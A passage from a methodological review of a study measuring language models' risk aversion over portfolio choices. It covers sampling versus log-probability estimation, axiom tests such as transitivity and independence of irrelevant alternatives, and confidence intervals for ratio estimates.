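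In one of these examples, GPT-4o mini sorts a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into a news category. It gives "Art" a probability of 97.2% and "Sports" 1.4%, a gap of 4.25 logits. A researcher who could only draw 20 answers would have a 57% chance of seeing "Art" every time, and would then know only that the gap was large. Querying each of these two models 800 times would have given Buchanan and Foster more precise data than 16,000 answers did, unless OpenAI had withdrawn the setting for these models by June 2026.

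Researchers who want to repeat the study with newer OpenAI models may have to sample choices instead of reading log-probabilities. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. But the user who started another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after turning reasoning off.

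The documentation also casts some doubt on the sampling settings reported for Claude. Buchanan and Foster report a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 for every model. Anthropic rejects any request that sets both, and its migration guide already gave the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher can therefore set only one and must accept the default for the other. For its later models, Anthropic gives a default top-p of 0.99, which discards the least likely tokens and keeps only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. If the two Claude models in the study had that default and Buchanan and Foster set only the temperature, a label with a probability above 99% would have been chosen every time, so all gaps beyond about 4.6 logits would have produced the same choices.

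### Why sampled answers need different menus

Even with the right settings, 20 answers reveal little about a menu on which the model almost always makes the same choice. If a model picks A with probability p, one answer carries p(1 − p) units of information about the logit gap. This is 0.25 when the model is indifferent and about 0.10 at a gap of 2. Gemini has the largest estimated scale among the closed models (κ = 1.04), so a utility difference of ten points gives it a gap of 10.4. At that gap, the less likely label would appear about once in 33,000 answers. Each answer would carry about 0.00003 units of information, so it would take about 8,200 answers to provide as much information as one answer at indifference.

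With logit data, a large gap is not a problem, because the researcher can read 10.4 as easily as 0.4. D-optimal selection therefore favors menus with extreme thresholds, but a closed model nearly always gives the same answer on these menus. Buchanan and Foster recommend sampling in two waves instead. The first wave uses a broad, balanced set of menus to get rough estimates of κ and β. The second collects more answers per menu and concentrates on menus where these estimates predict a near tie, while still letting the differences in return and in R vary independently.

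They also give a formula for the number of answers m to draw on each presentation (a menu or its mirror) to bring the standard error of β down to a target s. For mirrored menus and a model with no preference for either label, it simplifies to

m ≥ [τ²/(κ²s²)] × Σq(Δμ − βΔR)² / D*,

where q = p(1 − p), the sum runs over all presentations, and D* is the determinant with weighted sums in place of the means: ΣqΔμ² × ΣqΔR² − (ΣqΔμΔR)². The general version, which uses matrices, also allows for a label preference. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. The formula requires values of κ and β, which the researcher doesn't know yet, so Buchanan and Foster suggest trying a range of plausible values and taking the largest m.

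For the eight menus above, the formula reverses the ranking of the two sets. Suppose the model has a κ of 1 and a β of 0.004, the temperature is 1, and the target standard error is 0.0001. The spread set, which was much better for logits, needs about 370,000 answers per presentation. The matched set needs about 87 answers, because the model is close to indifferent on all four of its menus. But the matched set estimates κ with a standard error of about 0.7, which makes β hard to trust because κ is in its denominator.

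A mixture works better than either set. It keeps the matched menus with returns of 2% against 10% and 5% against 15%, and adds two menus whose thresholds lie moderately to either side of 0.004. One offers a 4% return with a standard deviation of 10% against 8% with 20%, and the other offers a 3% return with a standard deviation of 15% against 4% with 30%. By the formula, each presentation now needs about 20 answers, and the standard error of κ falls to about 0.18.

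The problem is more serious for some models than for others. With a κ of 0.3 instead of 1, the spread set would need about 1,300 answers per presentation, because the gaps would be smaller and the answers more varied. A model with stronger preferences can be harder to measure by counting. Buchanan and Foster still used the same menus and the same number of answers for every closed model, and did not run a second wave, because they wanted the models to be comparable. They acknowledge that this is not the most efficient design. To check the estimates for the open-weight models, they also drew a set of menus at random and tried two other wordings of the prompt.

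### Adding a third portfolio

Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives requires menus with three options. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, C, to a menu of two, with a lower expected return and a higher risk than both. For example, a researcher could add a portfolio with a 4% return and a 45% standard deviation to the 6%/12% menu, where the standard deviations are 15% and 40%. No one who likes return and dislikes risk would choose the added portfolio, so it should not change the odds between the other two.

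With three options, a single mirrored menu no longer cancels the effect of position, because the two original portfolios can occupy three different pairs of slots. Showing all six orders and averaging the gap between the original portfolios removes this effect. Suppose the first slot adds 1.2 logits, the second 0.3 and the third nothing, and the model's real preference for the safer portfolio is again 0.7. The gap ranges from −0.5 to 1.9 depending on the order, but its average is 0.7 because each portfolio appears twice in each slot and the slot effects cancel.

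Buchanan and Foster spell out this six-order average only for the menus they later used to retrain a model. For the test menus, they mention an analogous correction without giving its formula. With closed models that return no log-probabilities, the test also depends on how often the model chooses the less popular of the two original portfolios. At a gap of 3 logits, the model would choose it in only two or three of 50 answers, so a difference of one or two answers would change the estimated odds considerably.

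## Testing the axioms with two-option and three-option menus

A regression returns a κ and a β for almost any set of answers, including random ones, so a researcher needs evidence that a single utility function could have produced the choices before interpreting β. To check this, Buchanan and Foster use six tests, each based on an axiom that a utility function or the logit rule requires. Each test scores a model between 0 and 1.

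The table lists the open-weight models first and then the closed ones, each group in order of its IIA scores (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
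| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| *Random choice (calculated)* | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

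The table leaves out monotonicity and continuity because all twelve models score 1.000 on both. Random choice would score 0.500 on monotonicity and 0.992 on continuity. The random-choice scores are not from the paper. For monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, they are for a model that is equally likely to favor either option on each menu. For the other three tests, they are for a model that gives every label on the menu the same probability. Random choice scores above 0.99 on four of the six tests, so a high score does not always indicate consistent choices.

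### Completeness

In economics textbooks, preferences are complete if the chooser can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. Buchanan and Foster use a simpler requirement, that the model must answer with a label on the menu. Their index is the total probability of those labels,

completeness = P(A) + P(B),

averaged over 7,786 two-option prompts for each open-weight model. For closed models, it is the share of sampled answers that they could read as a valid label. The softmax rule gives every token some probability, so no model can reach exactly 1, and the scores of 1.000 for open-weight models are the result of rounding.

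A model that picked tokens at random from its whole vocabulary would score close to zero. In Llama 3.1, for example, only 15 of more than 100,000 tokens spell A or B. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which has the lowest score in the table at 0.758, therefore usually follows the instruction. Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to format their answers and may put an asterisk before the label. Such a model still chooses, but one token later, where the experiment doesn't record it. The roughly one quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's probability that falls on other tokens doesn't change the odds between A and B at the first token.

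Completeness is harder to achieve with longer lists. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, asked three older models which of 40 personal objects, such as an umbrella, mattered most for a car journey in given weather. When asked to rank all 40 objects at once, GPT-4 gave a valid ranking in only 7 of 23 situations and Llama 2 in none. When asked about two objects at a time, GPT-4 gave valid answers in 21 situations and Llama 2 in all 23.

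### Reflexivity

The reflexivity test offers the model the same portfolio under both labels. There are 170 such menus, one for each portfolio on the grid. Since the two options are identical, the model should give them the same probability:

reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].

This score equals 2/[1 + exp(|gap|/τ)], where the gap is the difference between the two labels' logits, and is therefore twice the less popular label's share of the valid answers. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.836, so it gives its less popular label 42% of the valid answers on average. Llama 3.1 70B gives its less popular label 13%, and Qwen 3 14B gives it about 0.05%.

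This is the only test that Buchanan and Foster run without correcting for position, because it measures the preference for a label or position. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 lean toward the first option. None of the closed models scores above 0.072, and sampling noise cannot explain such low scores. With 20 answers per menu, a model with no preference for either label would average about 0.82, because its answers would rarely split exactly ten to ten.

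Reflexivity scores also depend heavily on wording, so each score describes a model's behavior with a particular prompt. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a compact table, Ministral's score rose from 0.088 to 0.725. When they reworded the sentences more neutrally, Gemma 2's score fell from 0.797 to 0.173.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this failure has no economic consequences, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. That is true for these menus, but a preference for a label can also affect which of two different portfolios the investor chooses when their utilities are nearly equal.

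### Monotonicity

The monotonicity test uses the menus where one portfolio dominates the other. The model scores 1 on a menu if the dominant portfolio has the higher probability after the position correction, and 0 otherwise. A lead of 51% to 49% counts the same as a lead of 99% to 1%.

The models' perfect scores rule out some serious problems, such as ignoring the numbers or treating a high standard deviation as an advantage. The check is useful, since Reusens and colleagues had to exclude small models that appeared to prefer higher hotel prices.

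But the test cannot distinguish a cautious model from a bold one, because a β of zero or any positive value predicts the same choices on these menus. A model that likes risk, and so has a negative β, can also pass. Suppose one portfolio offers a 10% return with a standard deviation of 15%, and the other offers 8% with 40%. The first portfolio dominates, with 2 more points of return and 1,339 fewer units of R, so the formula predicts that the model will choose it for any β above −0.0015.

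A model could also get a perfect score by always choosing the option with the higher return, or always choosing the one with the lower standard deviation. Neither rule involves a trade-off between return and risk, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model makes one.

### Transitivity

If a model prefers portfolio a to b and b to c, it should also prefer a to c. If it prefers c to a instead, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap to a portfolio it prefers, and after three swaps it would be back to its original portfolio with less money. Economists call this a money pump.

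The logits from a single prompt cannot form a cycle because they are numbers. Buchanan and Foster therefore present the three pairs from each group of three portfolios in separate prompts. Each group takes six prompts, three menus and their mirrors, so the 1,080 prompts for each open-weight model cover 180 groups. They score a group only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as a over b and b over c, or the reverse. The group scores 1 if the third comparison agrees with the chain and 0 if it completes a cycle.

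Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. The first two comparisons form a chain in four of the eight outcomes, including both cycles. Every cycle is therefore scored, and random leanings would give a score of one half.

The models score between 0.857 and 1.000, well above that level. Buchanan and Foster's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, for Qwen 3 8B, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. About one in seven of Haiku's chains ended in a cycle. Some of these cycles may be due to sampling noise. Each sample has 50 answers, 25 for the menu and 25 for its mirror. If a model has no preference for either label and picks one portfolio 55% of the time, about 20% of such samples will show it picking the other portfolio more often. One such reversal can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. The open-weight scores don't have this noise.

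A high score on groups of three does not guarantee a usable ranking of many options. Karnysheva and colleagues had models compare every pair of 40 objects, and counted two objects as tied if the model answered that they were or if its answer changed when the order was swapped. They then put objects in the same group if a chain of preferences and ties connected them in both directions. This left about two groups on average for GPT-4 and Gemini and about one for Llama 2, compared with 3.6 for the study's imagined user. The method is strict because a single reversed comparison between the best and worst objects can merge everything between them. Scoring each object by how many others it beat kept about 25 levels for GPT-4.

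All the models do well on two of the tests, while random choice does not. Transitivity is the more informative of these two, but a model that always chose the higher return would also pass it, because returns form a ranking.

### Continuity

Suppose a model prefers portfolio a to b and b to c. If a researcher changes c into a in small steps, the model should at some point be indifferent between the changing portfolio and b. To test this, Buchanan and Foster compare b with several portfolios on the path from c to a. Let g be the log odds of the changing portfolio over b. The index is

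continuity = 1 if min(g) ≤ 0 ≤ max(g), and 0 otherwise,

where the minimum and maximum are over the points between the two ends. They use only paths whose ends the model has already ranked on opposite sides of b.

That condition makes the test very easy to pass. The log odds are negative at one end and positive at the other, so they must change sign somewhere. A model can fail only if the change comes before the first intermediate point or after the last one. With eight intermediate points, the number that Buchanan and Foster list for closed models, a model that leaned at random at each point would show both signs on 127 of 128 paths and score 0.992.

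The test also passes behavior that the axiom is meant to exclude. A model whose log odds stay at −5 for four points and then jump to 5 for the other four gets a score of 1. A model whose log odds rise evenly from −1.5 to −0.1 across the eight points, and reach 0.1 only at the end of the path, gets 0. Both failures that Buchanan and Foster describe, in a model they had fine-tuned, were also on paths where the log odds moved steadily in one direction.

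The index records only the signs of the log odds, so the scores cannot support their conclusion that the log odds move smoothly along the paths. With open-weight models, a researcher could measure smoothness directly by comparing the change in log odds at each step with the change that V predicts. This would reveal a jump even if the log odds crossed zero in the right place.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

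IIA is the modern name for Luce's axiom that adding options leaves the existing odds unchanged. Buchanan and Foster test it by adding a dominated third portfolio. Write D for the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios:

D = log[P(a)/P(b)] with two options − log[P(a)/P(b)] with three options.

The index is 2/[1 + exp(|D|)]. It is 1 when there is no change (D = 0), 0.76 for a change of 0.5, 0.54 for a change of 1, and 0.09 for a change of 3. A model that is always indifferent scores 1, because the odds between the original portfolios are even with or without the third.

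IIA is not always a reasonable requirement. In a well-known example from transport economics, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. IIA requires the probability of driving to fall from a half to a third, although the blue bus gives the commuter no new reason not to drive. The axiom is more reasonable when the added option is a dominated portfolio, because that portfolio is worse than both of the other options and does not duplicate either of them.

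All twelve models still fall short of a perfect score, ranging from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the index flattens out at large changes, an average score sets a lower limit on the average size of the change. This limit is 2.7 logits for Gemma 4, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 15, and 0.16 logits for Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 also had the lowest score among the open-weight models under both alternative wordings (0.281 and 0.260), so this result is not specific to one prompt.

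A large change in the odds can be a small change in choice probabilities. If a model starts at even odds, a change of 2.7 logits raises its probability of choosing a portfolio from 50% to 94%. If it starts at 95%, the same change raises the probability to only 99.7%. The IIA score is the same in both cases. The scores are also in logits, not in points of return, so a model with a large scale κ can score badly for a small change in utility.

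Across the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between IIA and reflexivity scores is only 0.24. This gives little support to their claim that the two scores covary strongly, or to their suggestion that the same sensitivity to position causes both failures. Gemma 2 has a high reflexivity score (0.797) and a low IIA score (0.327), while Gemini has a reflexivity score of 0.000 and an IIA score of 0.802.

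### Separating the third portfolio from the new text

Within a single prompt, IIA holds automatically because the probabilities of A and B share a denominator, so a violation can appear only between two prompts. Besides adding a third portfolio, the three-option prompt has another sentence with two more numbers, presents three options and allows three replies. All of this text can affect the logits of A and B, so the test cannot show whether the dominated portfolio itself caused a violation.

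It would help to add a control prompt with the same three-option wording and the same three permitted replies, but with a statement that Option C is not available this year in place of the dominated portfolio. As an invented example, suppose the gap between the original portfolios is 0.7 with two options, 1.5 in the control prompt and 1.6 with the dominated portfolio. Comparing the two-option prompt with the dominated-portfolio prompt gives a change of 0.9 and an IIA score of 0.58. But 0.8 of that change already appears in the control prompt, which has no third portfolio. Comparing the control prompt with the dominated-portfolio prompt gives a change of only 0.1 and a score of 0.95.

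The sentence about an unavailable option might itself affect the model's choices. The researcher can therefore also compare three-option prompts that differ only in the dominated portfolio used as Option C. If the numbers in Option C matter, the gap between the original portfolios will vary across these prompts. As before, the researcher should average each version over all six orders.

The longer prompt may also change the scale κ without changing how the model trades return against risk, and neither control would isolate this cause. Suppose two portfolios differ by 4 points of utility and κ falls from 1 to 0.6 when a third option appears. The scaled gap falls from 4 to 2.4, and the IIA score is 0.34, but β is the same and the model ranks every pair of portfolios as before.

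Researchers can check for this by using the three-option prompts to estimate κ and β separately, based on the gap between the two original portfolios. The price of risk estimated from two-option menus still applies to larger menus if only κ has changed, but not if β has changed too. Estimating the two separately would be more useful for interpreting β than the IIA score, which counts both cases as the same failure.

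### Decoys in other studies

Much of the earlier work on added options concerns decoys, which are worse than one of the other options but not clearly worse than both. Adding a decoy often makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the standard experiment to language models, offering two products and then adding a third that only one of them dominates.

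Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, used the same design for job candidates. In one example, the first nurse has 3 years of experience in clinical decisions and 6 in patient care, and the second has 6 and 3. The decoy has 2 and 5, which is less than the first nurse on both counts but more than the second in patient care. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six occupations and showed the candidates in all six orders. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities directly, and for GPT-4 they drew 100 answers per order.

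The decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it, in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. A detailed warning about the effect did not reliably remove it. With GPT-3.5, the effect appeared only when the decoy had the same gender as the candidate who dominated it, although gender had nothing to do with the qualifications.

Valkanova and Yordanov then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. Decoys that were dominated by both other candidates had little influence on the choice. The third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test is the counterpart of these decoys, but it moved the odds considerably. Lopsided menus are unlikely to explain the difference, because Valkanova and Yordanov designed their pairs to be evenly matched, and a given change in the log odds changes probabilities most when the odds are even. However, the two tests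 also used different models, tasks and measures.

Some of the decoys in their study were better qualified than the other candidates but had no work permit, so the model was not supposed to hire them. These decoys still affected some choices, though less consistently. An option that the model cannot choose may therefore influence it if the prompt describes the option's merits, so the control prompt should not give a return or a standard deviation for the unavailable Option C.

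### Unrelated options and larger menus

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, come closest to separating the effect of a particular third option from the effect of adding any third option. They studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns a text to one of several categories and returns a probability for each. Most of the texts were customer requests, and the categories described what the customer wanted. The researchers measured the log odds between the right category and its strongest rival, first with only those two listed and then with a third added.

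The experiment used almost 300,000 queries to test hypotheses registered in advance. The main comparison used 647 texts, selected because both the right category and its rival had a real chance of being chosen. The third category was sometimes similar to the right category or its rival, sometimes a rewording of the rival, and sometimes from an unrelated subject.

In the two main collections of texts, even an unrelated category shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Categories similar to one of the original two shifted them by 0.24 to 0.32, and rewordings of the rival by 0.43 to 0.52. These figures are root-mean-square averages after removing noise. An unrelated category therefore produced a large part of the shift that a similar one did. The unrelated categories mostly strengthened an existing leaning, as a change in κ would, but Rajput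 and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

They also tested a system that scored each category on its own before turning the scores into probabilities, and its log odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03. When they tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the categories in its prompt, the log odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. That corresponds to an IIA score of roughly 0.66 to 0.50, in the middle of Buchanan and Foster's range. This supports the idea that the failure comes from reading the options together. But these tasks have right answers, so they show how models score categories, not how they weigh one good against another.

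When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category, the other categories on the list hardly affected the scores. But the highest-scoring category was the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than the category Jev chose when it could compare the options. Jev's odds did depend on the menu when it compared them.

Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With all the answers listed, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the rarely chosen answer "not at all important" is removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between these two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, for an IIA score of 0.59.

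These shifts limit what two-option menus can predict. If IIA held, a researcher could calculate the probabilities for any longer menu from the odds of its pairs. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tried this with another model that chooses among listed answers. The calculated probability of the right answer differed from the measured one by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. In 22% to 38% of the model's errors on the longer lists, the model had preferred the right answer to each of the others in direct comparisons. A β estimated from two-option menus may therefore describe pairwise choices well but poorly predict how often a model picks each of ten funds.

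### How sampling noise lowers the IIA score

For the GPT and Claude models, Buchanan and Foster estimate the odds from 50 answers per prompt, so chance alone makes the odds appear to change. Suppose a model picks each of the original portfolios half the time, and the third portfolio has no effect. The standard error of the log odds from 50 answers is √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.40, so its typical size is about 0.32. A change of 0.32 gives an IIA score of 0.84, although the true score is 1.

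More menus would not fix this. The index uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so chance increases and decreases both lower the score instead of canceling out. Combining each prompt with a mirror that has its own 50 answers would help somewhat, reducing the typical change to 0.23 and raising the score to about 0.89.

The problem is worse when one portfolio is much more popular. If the model picks it 90% of the time, 50 answers per prompt give an average score of about 0.75 even with no true change. If the model picks it 95% of the time, about 8% of 50-answer samples would not include the other portfolio at all. The estimated log odds in those samples would be infinite unless the researcher adjusted the counts, and the score would then depend on the adjustment.

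Rajput and colleagues offer a remedy. They measure every list of options twice and use the differences between repeats to estimate the noise. If n₂ is the difference between the two measurements with two options, and n₃ the difference with three, they calculate

D² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

Each repeat difference contains the noise of two measurements, so half the sum of their squares equals, on average, the noise in D². Subtracting this correction from D² leaves, on average, the square of the true change. In the example with even odds, D² and the correction both average 0.16, so the result averages zero. A researcher with 50 answers per prompt could split them into two batches of 25 and apply the same correction.

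The four GPT and Claude models score between 0.301 and 0.586. Noise at even odds is not enough to explain these scores, but it does make them incomparable with the open-weight scores, which come from exact logits. Gemini belongs with the open-weight models here because Buchanan and Foster read its log-probabilities. Its score of 0.802 is the highest of the five closed models. To give both sides the same noise, the researcher could draw 50 simulated answers per prompt from each open-weight model's known probabilities and calculate the index from those counts. Without that step, GPT-4o's 0.301 and Qwen 3 14B's 0.322 look almost the same, though GPT-4o's odds may well be more stable.

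## Estimating the parameters

Researchers can estimate κ and β from exact logits by least squares, or from counted answers by finding the parameters that make the observed answers most likely. Both methods fit the same equation, in which the gap between two portfolios is κΔμ − κβΔR, and both obtain β as a ratio of two slopes.

### Fitting logit gaps by least squares

The observed-logit estimator starts from the position-corrected gaps. The table shows three menus with invented logits. A is the safer portfolio in each original menu, and a positive gap means the model favors A.

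| Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Gap | Gap on the mirror | Corrected gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6%, 15% | 12%, 40% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 4%, 10% | 8%, 20% | 0.1 | 2.5 | −1.2 | −1.03 |
| 9%, 10% | 10%, 55% | 7.7 | −5.5 | 6.6 | 6.64 |

The next step is to choose θ₁ and θ₂ so that θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR comes as close as possible to the corrected gaps, measured by the sum of squared misses. Write S(x, y) for the sum of x times y over all menus, and Δz for the corrected gap. The solution is

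θ₁ = [S(ΔR, ΔR)·S(Δμ, Δz) − S(Δμ, ΔR)·S(ΔR, Δz)] / D,

θ₂ = [S(Δμ, Δμ)·S(ΔR, Δz) − S(Δμ, ΔR)·S(Δμ, Δz)] / D,

with D = S(Δμ, Δμ)·S(ΔR, ΔR) − S(Δμ, ΔR)². This D is the determinant from the design of the menus, multiplied by the square of the number of menus.

For the three menus, θ₁ = 0.467 and θ₂ = −0.00241, so κ = 0.467 and β = 0.00241/0.467 ≈ 0.0052. The last column of the table shows the gaps these values imply.

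The regression has no intercept because the corrected gap should be zero when Δμ and ΔR are both zero. An intercept would also give an advantage to whichever portfolio the researcher called A in the original menu. A regression with an intercept on all six uncorrected gaps gives the same two slopes as the regression on corrected gaps, and its intercept is 1.2, the average advantage of label A.

### Fitting counted answers by maximum likelihood

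With a closed model, the researcher has only counts, such as 14 answers of A out of 20. She could turn each count into log odds and run the same regression, but a menu with 20 answers of A out of 20 would have infinite log odds. Buchanan and Foster therefore fit the choice probabilities directly:

p = 1/[1 + exp(−(α + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR))], with γ₁ = κ/τ and γ₂ = −κβ/τ.

The intercept α accounts for the average advantage of label A. If Y of the n valid answers to a menu are A, and the formula predicts A with probability p, the menu adds Y ln p + (n − Y) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. A computer searches for the α, γ₁ and γ₂ that maximize the total across menus. For example, a menu with 14 answers of A out of 20 valid answers adds −12.3 if p is 0.67, but −15.3 if p is 0.9. Answers that are neither A nor B count only toward completeness.

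At the maximum of the likelihood, the predicted number of A answers across all menus equals the observed number. The same is true when each answer is weighted by its menu's Δμ or ΔR. These three conditions determine the three parameters, which give κ = τγ₁ and β = −γ₂/γ₁.

If the temperature is unknown, the researcher can estimate β but not κ. She can still predict choices at the same unknown setting, but she cannot compare the model's scale with another model's. When the temperature is known, Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating the estimate at other temperatures as a check. The estimate of β should stay the same, and γ₁ should change in inverse proportion to the temperature.

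A single intercept corrects for label effects less well than mirroring does with logits. Suppose label A has an advantage of 2 logits on half the menus and a disadvantage of 2 on the other half, averaging zero. A model that prefers one portfolio by 1 logit would choose it 95% of the time when the label helps and 27% of the time when it hurts. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45 logits. The same effects would reduce a gap of 5 to about 3.7. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the estimates of both κ and β can be wrong. Mirroring with logits avoids this problem because it corrects each menu separately.

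### Confidence intervals for a ratio

Either method gives two slopes with standard errors, but the researcher wants an interval for their ratio. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no mean or variance, because the denominator is occasionally so close to zero that the ratio becomes enormous.

The usual solution is the delta method, which treats the ratio as if it were a straight-line function of the two slopes near their estimated values. It gives

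Var(β) ≈ [Var(θ₂) + 2β·Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + β²·Var(θ₁)] / θ₁²,

and a 95% interval of β plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The interval is always symmetric and always finite.

Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. If b is the true risk aversion, then θ₂ + bθ₁ equals zero. The researcher tests this for every candidate b and keeps the ones that the data do not reject:

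|θ₂ + bθ₁| ≤ 1.96 × √[Var(θ₂) + 2b·Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + b²·Var(θ₁)].

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the ends of the interval. In *Ratios of Parameters*, Lye and Hirschberg show how to solve it in a few extra lines of code, using only the slopes, their variances and their covariance.

The two methods can disagree considerably. Suppose θ₁ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, θ₂ is −0.0005 with a standard error of 0.0001, and their errors are independent. The estimate of β is 0.005. The delta method gives an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0094, and Fieller's method gives one from 0.0023 to 0.0236. The delta interval includes values of β near zero, which imply almost no risk aversion and are inconsistent with the data. It also leaves out high values that are consistent with the data, since it is quite possible that θ₁ is 0.03, which would more than triple β.

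If the standard error of θ₁ were 0.06, θ₁ would no longer differ significantly from zero. Fieller's method would then exclude only the values between about −0.028 and 0.002, and every other value would remain possible. According to a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that Franz describes, any method that always produces a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, unless the denominator is guaranteed to be at least some fixed distance from zero. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, have the same limitation, as does reporting an estimate only when its Fieller interval is finite.

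*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports simulations in which delta intervals covered the true ratio too rarely, even with fairly large samples, when the denominator was close to zero. It also notes that users can't detect the problem from the output. However, *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) found that the delta method with a bias correction performed about as well as Fieller's in many small-sample simulations, and recommends it for its simplicity. Franz also found the delta method to be a very good approximation when the denominator's standard error is small relative to the denominator. The ratio of κ to its standard error is therefore the first thing to check.

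In *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, conference slides written before they had results, Buchanan and Foster (2026) planned to use Fieller-type intervals for sampled choices when the ratio was weak. The finished paper uses the delta method for every model. This probably makes little difference, because even Gemini's κ, the least certain relative to its size, is 5.4 standard errors from zero (1.044, with a standard error of 0.192). The smallest κ, for Llama 3.1 8B, is about 17 standard errors from zero.

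Gemini's estimates also show why the covariance matters. The standard error of κ is 18% of the estimate. If the errors in the two slopes were independent, the standard error of β would also be at least 18% of β, and the table would show it as 0.001. It shows 0.000, so the errors must largely cancel in the ratio. This happens when the data determine the relative weight of return and risk much more precisely than the overall size of the logits. If the error in κ came entirely from rescaling both slopes by the same factor, the Fieller interval for Gemini would be only about 7% wider than the delta interval.

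### What a standard error means without sampling

For the closed models, a standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the researcher drew new answers to the same menus. Estimates for the open-weight models have no such variation, because running Qwen 3 14B again on the same 1,360 prompts would produce the same logits and therefore the same κ and β.

The regression still produces standard errors, because the corrected gaps don't lie exactly on the fitted surface. Buchanan and Foster attribute these deviations to departures from the formula and use them to check it. The standard errors measure roughly how much the estimates would vary between sets of menus, provided that the menus are a random sample from a larger collection. But D-optimal selection picks extreme menus. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random instead, Qwen 3 14B's κ changed from 0.63 to 0.87, or by 38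 of the reported standard errors.

These standard errors can also shrink without new information. Copying every row of the data would reduce them by about 30%, because the regression would count the copies as independent observations. Adding many menus nearly identical to existing ones would have much the same effect.

### Estimates for twelve models

The table gives the estimates from the main experiment, with the open-weight models first. The paper reports β to six decimals for the open-weight models, in an appendix, but only to three for the closed models. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the fitted probability of choosing the safer portfolio from the 6%/12% menu at temperature 1, calculated from each model's β and κ with no advantage for either label. The ranges show how far the rounding of β alone could move this probability.

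| Model | β | κ | R² or pseudo-R² | Chance of safer portfolio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.889 | 39% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.936 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.977 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.911 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 57% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.897 | 74% |
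| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.634 | 42–57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.750 | 40–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.886 | 30–67% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.425 | 55–65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.822 | 80–88% |

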